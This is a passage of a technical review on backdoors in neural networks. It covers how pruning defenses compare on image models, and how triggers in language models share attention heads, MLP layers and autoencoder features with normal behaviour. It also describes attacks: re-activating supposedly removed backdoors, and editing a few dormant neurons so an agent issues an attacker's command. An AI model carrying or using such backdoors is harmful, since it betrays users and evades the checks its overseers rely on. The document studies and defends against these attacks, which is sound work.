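Adversarial neuron pruning worked on the patch every time, while fine-pruning removed anywhere from nearly all of the backdoor to none of it. For the blended trigger, the NTT group's results reverse those of the other two studies. Across the group's six CIFAR-10 backdoors, attack success averaged 19.6% after fine-pruning and 49.3% after adversarial neuron pruning. The studies used different training schedules and gave each defense different amounts of clean data, and the NTT group used a 10% poisoning rate, twice that of Xu and colleagues. The type of trigger alone evidently doesn't determine whether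 removing quiet neurons will work.

Dunnett and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They tested all 288 combinations of eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates, each with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. The table shows the median attack success and, after the slash, the median reduction in clean accuracy.

| Clean images per class | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Pruning after unlearning and recovery | Invertible masks |
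|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5% / 3.2% | 51.4% / 0.0% | 71.1% / 0.0% | 5.6% / 17.3% |
| 10 | 6.0% / 6.2% | 25.2% / 0.0% | 80.6% / 0.0% | 4.7% / 9.8% |
| 100 | 12.4% / 0.4% | 16.7% / 0.0% | 80.6% / 0.0% | 4.2% / 6.5% |

Median attack success was lower after fine-pruning than after any of the five later pruning methods that Dunnett and colleagues compared with their own. An earlier survey by the same researchers found that newer pruning methods rarely improve on fine-pruning consistently. These findings are the best evidence against concluding from Xu and colleagues' results that clean activation is generally a worse guide to pruning than sensitivity.

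Fine-pruning's advantage does not show that backdoors rely on neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Fine-pruning ends with fine-tuning, while adversarial neuron pruning and pruning after unlearning do not, so its advantage may come from the extra training. The zeros in the table also suggest that the later methods often removed very little. If a defense leaves clean accuracy unchanged and attack success at 80%, it may have stopped pruning before it reached the backdoor neurons, and the result would then reveal little about how well it ranks neurons for removal.

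Of the four, the invertible masks reduced attack success the most, but they also reduced clean accuracy the most. The loss in clean accuracy fell from 17.3% to 6.5% as the clean data increased from 2 to 100 images per class. If the loss came entirely from pruning neurons used for both the backdoor and clean classification, more data should not have helped so much. Much of the loss at 2 images per class therefore probably came from imprecise pruning.

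### Layers, stopping rules and settings

The choice of layer could account for some failures of fine-pruning. The 2018 defense pruned only the last convolutional layer, while adversarial neuron pruning scores neurons throughout the network. In a residual network, the trigger's signal can also bypass that layer and reach the classifier, even if every channel that is only weakly active on clean images has been pruned from it. Fine-pruning limited to that layer could therefore fail even if no trigger neuron is active on clean images. The bypass can't always matter, though, because Zhong and colleagues disabled a backdoor in a residual network by pruning near the output.

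The result of a pruning defense also depends on when the defender stops. Li, Lyu and colleagues prune neurons until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable, and other researchers may set a different limit. In a backdoored graph diffusion model, a network that generates graphs by gradually removing noise, attack success was 95% at a pruning rate of 10%, 67% at 20% and 54% at 30%, by which point the share of generated graphs that were valid had fallen to 86%. A defender who wanted nearly all graphs to be valid would have had to stop while the backdoor still worked most of the time. Shared neurons could cause both declines, but so could a ranking that mixes trigger neurons with unrelated neurons the model needs.

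Wu and Wang fine-tuned their networks without pruning at two learning rates, which control the size of each training step. Doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the blended backdoor's success from 47.2% to 10.2%, but raised the average loss of clean accuracy across six attacks from 3.5 to 7.0 points. Fine-pruning, which fine-tunes a network after pruning it, can therefore fail at a low learning rate and succeed at a higher one, even when the same neurons are removed.

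Default settings cause more visible failures. When the NTT group applied Lipschitz pruning to a warping backdoor on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 10.2% and attack success was 100%, which means the network was giving nearly every image the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues used the same defense on the same type of backdoor and got 91.5% clean accuracy and 2.1% attack success. In the NTT group's larger ResNet-50 networks, clean accuracy averaged only 33.8% after adversarial neuron pruning. These failures are mostly evidence that a threshold was wrong for the network, and provide little evidence about where the backdoor was.

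A defender would notice a collapse like that and change the settings. Xu and colleagues changed FT-SAM's settings on ImageNet200 (200 image classes) because the default schedule had cut clean accuracy to 46.5%. But the defender gets no such warning when a defense preserves clean accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place. Published comparisons at default settings may therefore underestimate what a ranking could achieve with better settings, though only someone who knows the trigger could reliably choose them.

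The outcome can also depend on the architecture and data. Lipschitz pruning removed the warping backdoor and the one whose trigger varies with the image from ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet200, where Xu and colleagues used the InceptionNeXt architecture, the two attacks still succeeded 99.8% and 84.5% of the time after pruning. FT-SAM reduced both rates to below 1%. The backdoors may have had less prominent neurons in the larger network, or large weights may have been a less reliable sign of which neurons carried them. In either case, the good results on CIFAR-10 don't establish that a few sensitive channels carry most backdoors.

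### Backdoors that outlast a defense

Low attack success is also weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because an attack counts as a failure whenever the network gives a triggered image any label other than the attacker's, even another wrong one. Dunnett and colleagues separately measured how well each defense restored the correct labels, on a scale where 0 means full recovery. With 100 clean images per class, the median score was 37 for fine-pruning, 57 for adversarial neuron pruning and 21 for the invertible masks.

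If pruning had deleted only neurons that serve the trigger, most images with a small patch should have returned to their correct class. Poor recovery could mean that the trigger still disturbs neurons the clean task uses, or that the defense damaged those neurons. However, some triggers cover the whole image, which makes it harder for even a network without a backdoor to recognize. The recovery scores would be better evidence of sharing if the researchers compared them with clean networks' scores on the same triggered images.

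A backdoor can also remain in a network after its attack success rate has dropped to almost zero. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense Through Re-activation Attack*, found that the original backdoors were still present after several kinds of defense. The usual trigger no longer worked, but a modified trigger could bring the behavior back.

This is possible because whether an attack succeeds depends on which class scores highest. In the earlier example of a layer with four prominent trigger neurons and 200 minor ones, the attack fails once the four are removed, although more than a quarter of the trigger's effect remains. Successful pruning therefore shows that the removed neurons were necessary for the original trigger to work, but not that they contained the whole backdoor. The remaining part could depend on neurons the network also uses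 for clean inputs.

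## Evidence from backdoored language models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments classify images. Language models have different parts and produce text one piece at a time, so neither the dormant-neuron premise nor the evidence against it automatically applies to them. Much of the detailed evidence on language models comes from three 2026 studies of the same two backdoors by a group at Inria, a French research institute. The group found that the backdoors share attention heads with normal behavior and probably share late layers too, but it is less clear whether they share neurons.

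### Heads, neurons, the residual stream and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In the 8-billion-parameter model that the Inria group studied most closely, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds to the list twice, first from attention and then from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

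Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads, which makes 1,024 in all. For every token, a head gives weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream.

The units inside an MLP are the closest match to the neurons of the earlier sections. In most current models, the activation of such a neuron is a product:

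activation = silu(g · r) × (u · r), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the residual stream after rescaling, and g and u are two sets of weights. Unlike ReLU, silu is never exactly zero for negative inputs; at z = −5 it is about −0.03. These neurons can therefore be nearly dormant, but they are almost never dormant in the strict sense used in 2018. Their activations can also be negative, so an average close to zero may come from large values that cancel out.

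A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where x is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is a strength of zero or more. For any one token, training keeps most of the strengths at zero. The directions are known as features.

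Findings about attention heads or features don't transfer directly to neurons. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so a head has no off state and it makes little sense to ask whether one is dormant. Each head in the 8-billion-parameter model also outputs 128 numbers, and a trigger and a clean feature could pass through the same head as different combinations of those numbers.

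A backdoor feature can be inactive until the trigger appears even though every coordinate that carries it is active on clean inputs, because its direction may spread a small change over the whole residual stream. In that case, a defender can't remove the feature by deleting coordinates that are inactive on clean inputs.

### Heads that set the output language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers had planted two harmless triggers, each three Latin words long, in the models' training text. The text switched from English to French after one trigger and to German after the other. Nothing in the training favored sharing parts of the network between the triggers and clean features, so these are ordinary backdoors.

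The researchers located the relevant heads with a method called activation patching. They ran a model on English passages followed by the real trigger and recorded each head's average output. They then ran it on the same kind of passage with a fake trigger of equal length, replaced one head's output with the recorded average, and calculated

effect of the head = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

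where y is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. A large effect means that the head carries information from the trigger that pushes the model towards the other language. To find the heads that represent the output language without any trigger, they made the same comparison between a passage in the target language and one in English. They used 1,000 passages and ten fake triggers per language.

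Lasnier and colleagues then compared the ten strongest heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Across the three model sizes, the index for a trigger and its own language was between 0.18 and 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8-billion model, it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German.

The baseline was two sets of ten heads drawn at random from the whole model. Their expected index would be below 0.01, and they would share five heads less than once in a million draws. This baseline exaggerates how surprising the overlap is, because the strongest heads are mostly in later layers. But even two sets drawn from the top third of the 8-billion-parameter model's layers would share only about 0.3 heads on average. The overlap would be less surprising if only a few dozen heads strongly affected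 the next token in any situation, since two sets of ten drawn from 30 heads would share about three. Comparing the sets with heads that represent something unrelated to language, such as the topic of a passage, would help rule this out.

Two other results support the idea that the triggers use existing language heads. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, rely on many of the same heads as French and German, so the poisoning is unlikely to have created those heads. In each model, the head with the most overlap also produces similar outputs for a trigger and for natural text in the same language, with cosine similarities between 0.37 and 0.80, apart from 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Outputs for different languages are much less alike. This makes it less likely that the trigger and the language share a head but use unrelated directions.

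Patching shows that a head can push the model towards a language, but not that the model depends on that head. To test that, Lasnier and colleagues removed the overlapping heads and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse. Removing them made German much harder to predict than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after German text. This is good evidence that the backdoor and natural German causally depend on some of the same heads. But in the two larger models, removing the overlapping French heads had almost no effect on French in either case. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. The French heads are therefore shared in that both behaviors use them, though neither seems to depend on them.

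### Where the trigger's signal joins ordinary French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger's nine tokens at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens, the effect of these heads disappeared. The study compares the trigger only with corrupted and scrambled versions of itself, so it doesn't show whether the same heads also piece together ordinary words, though they may well do so.

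In the middle layers, the trigger's signal looks unlike French. Kulumba and his co-authors trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French from English using the residual stream. The probes recognized natural French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English for most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. Corrupting the residual stream at the last trigger token stopped the switch to French no matter which layer the researchers corrupted, so the signal was present throughout.

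Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the direction that separates French from English. They also found that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hardest to see, so the geometric claim is weaker than the causal one. Still, the trigger seems to have its own representation in the middle of the network.

The last layer's MLP then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect. Kulumba et al. conclude that it handles the trigger's signal and natural French in the same way. This is the result that bears most directly on the dormant-neuron premise, because an MLP consists of neurons. But they patched all of the MLP's thousands of neurons together, so the trigger could still work through a few that natural French never uses. Testing this would require patching neurons one at a time.

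If the trigger merges with ordinary French only near the end of the network, the pattern is probably the reverse of that in image networks, where a trigger and clean features almost have to share the first layer's filters but can separate later.

Kulumba and colleagues also warn that blocking the trigger this way can damage the model. When they corrupted the last trigger token, the model sometimes produced nonsense, but they did not measure how much normal ability it lost. This is weak evidence that the trigger shares anything specific with clean behavior, because the model always predicts the next word from the residual stream at the final token. Corrupting that stream would do harm even if the trigger had its own direction there.

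### Features that detect and features that control

A defender would do better to remove only the trigger's part of the signal. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) tried to isolate it with sparse autoencoders trained on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. They looked for features that were active at the last trigger token but inactive on both ordinary translation requests and samples of the models' training data. Without the translation requests, a feature for French in general could be mistaken for a trigger feature.

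They scored each feature by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and R is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. A score of 1 means that the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no clean text. Then they tested control in two ways, by removing selected features from triggered prompts and by adding a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger.

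A feature can apparently detect the trigger without passing on anything the backdoor depends on. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all had features with a perfect detection score of 1. But adding one of these attention features produced French in only 1% of ordinary prompts, and removing the selected features from the attention autoencoder did not weaken the backdoor at all.

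Removing selected features from the residual stream cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and in German from 92% to 0%. The starting figures were measured after the autoencoder's approximation had replaced the real activations, which can weaken a backdoor by itself. Adding a single feature produced French in 89% of ordinary prompts, but almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute the German result to the models having seen little German, which made up less than 1% of their training text.

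Much of the original premise seems to hold for features. Some are nearly inactive on clean text but respond to the trigger, and removing features chosen for this property disables the backdoor. This is compatible with the overlapping heads, because a dedicated direction can pass through shared components. It doesn't show that the backdoor has dedicated neurons, since the direction may involve every dimension of the residual stream. F1, induced switching and suppressed switching also don't measure whether the model still writes ordinary French and English as well as it did before the features were removed.

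The result depends heavily on knowing the trigger. About 1% of the examples used to train these autoencoders contained a trigger. When the researchers trained the same type of autoencoder on the original training mixture, where about 0.02% of examples did, the best removal in layer 15 lowered triggered French by only 38 points and triggered German by 2.

Autoencoders trained without any triggers hint at where in the network the trigger's signal begins to share directions with ordinary text. In layer 15, some of them lowered triggered French to 16% and German to 0% before the researchers removed any features. The directions those autoencoders had learned from ordinary text apparently could not express the trigger's signal. In layer 26, similar autoencoders preserved the backdoors, and removing selected features cut French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. This suggests that the signal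 was by then at least partly in directions that ordinary text also uses. The evidence is not conclusive, because an autoencoder can also lose information by approximating badly.

By the last layer, the trigger is hard to distinguish from its effect, the switch to French. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from those prompts, and it mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features didn't suppress the switch. This fits Kulumba et al.'s account, in which the signal has become ordinary French by the time it leaves the network.

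### Features shared among backdoors

Some studies use "shared" differently, to describe a feature that several backdoors have in common. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one and ranked features by how much their average activation differed. They tested three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it insert a fixed message, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

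The researchers then tested these features on four backdoors they had not used to select them. Suppressing one feature cut attack success by 96% for a backdoor that altered sentiment labels and by 79% for one that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named certain countries. Suppressing a different feature fully stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests. The features had less influence on a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where suppressing the most effective one cut attack success by 42%.

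None of this implies that clean inputs use the features. A feature could respond to every backdoor in a model and never activate on clean text, and a defender could then remove several backdoors at once without affecting the model's behavior on clean text. The features common to the French and German triggers might also be inactive on clean text. Antoun and his co-authors found such common features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model and in none of the 10 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

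Clean behavior probably does use the five features found by Mahmoud and colleagues, though perhaps only rarely. The evidence for this is indirect. The team used publicly available autoencoders, which other researchers had presumably trained on the original, clean models, and an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a direction that its training text never activates.

### Language switching as a special case

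Sharing is unusually easy to find when the trigger switches the language, because the backdoor's effect is itself a normal skill. To write French without using any of the parts that normally produce French, the model would have to learn the language twice, and nothing in training favors that. Some overlap in the late layers is almost inevitable, so it is little evidence of whether the network recognizes the trigger with dedicated neurons.

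The overlapping heads also come from two tests that measure the same outcome, the probability of a French or German word. A head that directly promotes French words will rank high in both. Such a head is shared, but it helps produce the output rather than detect the trigger.

However, many of the backdoors that people worry about have the same structure. When a trigger makes a model help with a harmful request, the model uses its normal ability to follow instructions, which safety training had taught it to withhold for such requests. Antoun and colleagues give this as a reason their findings might extend to other backdoors, though they expect the division into detecting and controlling features to carry over better than the particular layers.

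Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, provide some evidence from backdoors of this kind. They planted three types in two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 50 harmful requests with a trigger attached, and tested them on 50 others. They then compared the models' activations for benign requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer, activations for harmful requests were much the same with and without the trigger, as their similar wording would suggest. Overall, though, they report that the trigger made activations for harmful requests similar to those for benign ones.

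This suggests that when a harmful request contains the trigger, the model enters the state that normally leads it to help. The result is evidence only of entangled representations, but it indicates that backdoors reuse ordinary processing for more than language switching.

A backdoor whose output is not a normal skill would be a stricter test. One candidate is the gibberish that Souly and colleagues trained their models to produce, because a model has no obvious existing components for it. If gibberish backdoors also shared most of their heads and neurons with clean behavior, the choice of output could not explain the sharing. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing components as the triggers they studied do.

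### Heads that turn to the trigger

Older language models provide apparent evidence that backdoors use dedicated parts. Lyu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, examined backdoored versions of BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once. The models classified reviews as positive or negative, and a trigger word reversed the answer. In some attention heads, most tokens gave their highest attention weight to the trigger whenever it was present. For film reviews, 79% of the backdoored models had at least one head that switched from a sentiment word to the trigger, compared with 10% of clean models.

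But these heads were also active on clean reviews. For example, a head that attended to the trigger word "entirely" attended to "brilliant" in the same review without the trigger. On average, the trigger diverted about five of the seven heads that focused on sentiment words and 14 of the 47 that focused on punctuation and similar markers. The response to the trigger is specific, but it occurs in heads that also process clean inputs, so the results count against the premise, as far as it can apply to heads at all.

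Lyu also removed the diverted heads. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 points, depending on the dataset, so these heads contribute to the backdoor. Since such attacks usually succeed more than 95% of the time, most triggered reviews must still have received the wrong label. Removing the heads that focused on sentiment words changed accuracy by at most 2.8 points, while removing only the punctuation heads raised it by 15 to 22. The removal also blocked a connection that lets information bypass a head, so part of the gain may have come from cutting off other signals. The gain was measured only on triggered reviews, so it doesn't show how much the clean task depended on these heads.

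Later work found related patterns in attention heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that a trigger makes certain heads unusually similar to one another because they all attend to it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced the attention weights of single heads with equal weights and found that attack success fell most for heads in two layers. This backdoor is more concentrated than the one for the French trigger, where each early head contributed very little. The difference could be because the backdoor in *Backdoor Collapse* was added in a later training stage, while the French trigger was in the original training text.

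Attackers can also deliberately concentrate attention on the trigger. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023), also by Lyu's group, adds a term to the training loss that makes chosen heads attend to the trigger. The number of heads made little difference to how well the attack worked, so this kind of backdoor doesn't seem to need a particular set of them.

### Backdoors in a few neurons

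The best evidence that a language-model backdoor can depend on a small set of neurons comes from DeCNIP, a pruning defense by Li, Han and their co-authors. It first searches for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were benign, which serve as a substitute for the unknown trigger. It then removes the neurons most closely tied to these tokens' effect.

Across six open models, removing 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept an average of 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. This supports two of the premise's three claims, that a network can do without its trigger neurons and that removing them disables the backdoor. But the small drop in performance is less informative than it looks. A 7-billion-parameter model has roughly 350,000 MLP neurons, so if those are the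 ones counted, the defense removed about 350, and a model might well lose that many ordinary neurons without much harm.

The success of DeCNIP does not show that the neurons were dormant either, because the defense selects neurons by their connection to the backdoor, not by low activation on clean inputs. Xu and colleagues used a similar approach in image networks. Li, Han and colleagues themselves report that existing pruning methods for language models, which mostly aim to make models faster, severely reduce the models' abilities when used against backdoors.

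Attackers can put a backdoor in dormant neurons. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They edited fewer than ten neurons directly, without retraining the model. One edited 8-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the ordinary cases tested. The backdoor was less reliable in a larger model, with success rates of 51% to 84%.

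Zeng and colleagues call a neuron "dormant" if removing it hardly changes the model's predictions on normal inputs. This is closer to a small change in clean loss than to the 2018 criterion of zero output. Their attack is the reverse of the pruning-aware attack, but both show only that an attacker can choose where to put a backdoor.

Zeng and his co-authors note that the neurons they edited are natural targets for a pruning defense, but that this doesn't show whether a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor. Inspecting the weights may be more promising. Without using a clean copy for comparison, a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models, though it also wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones.
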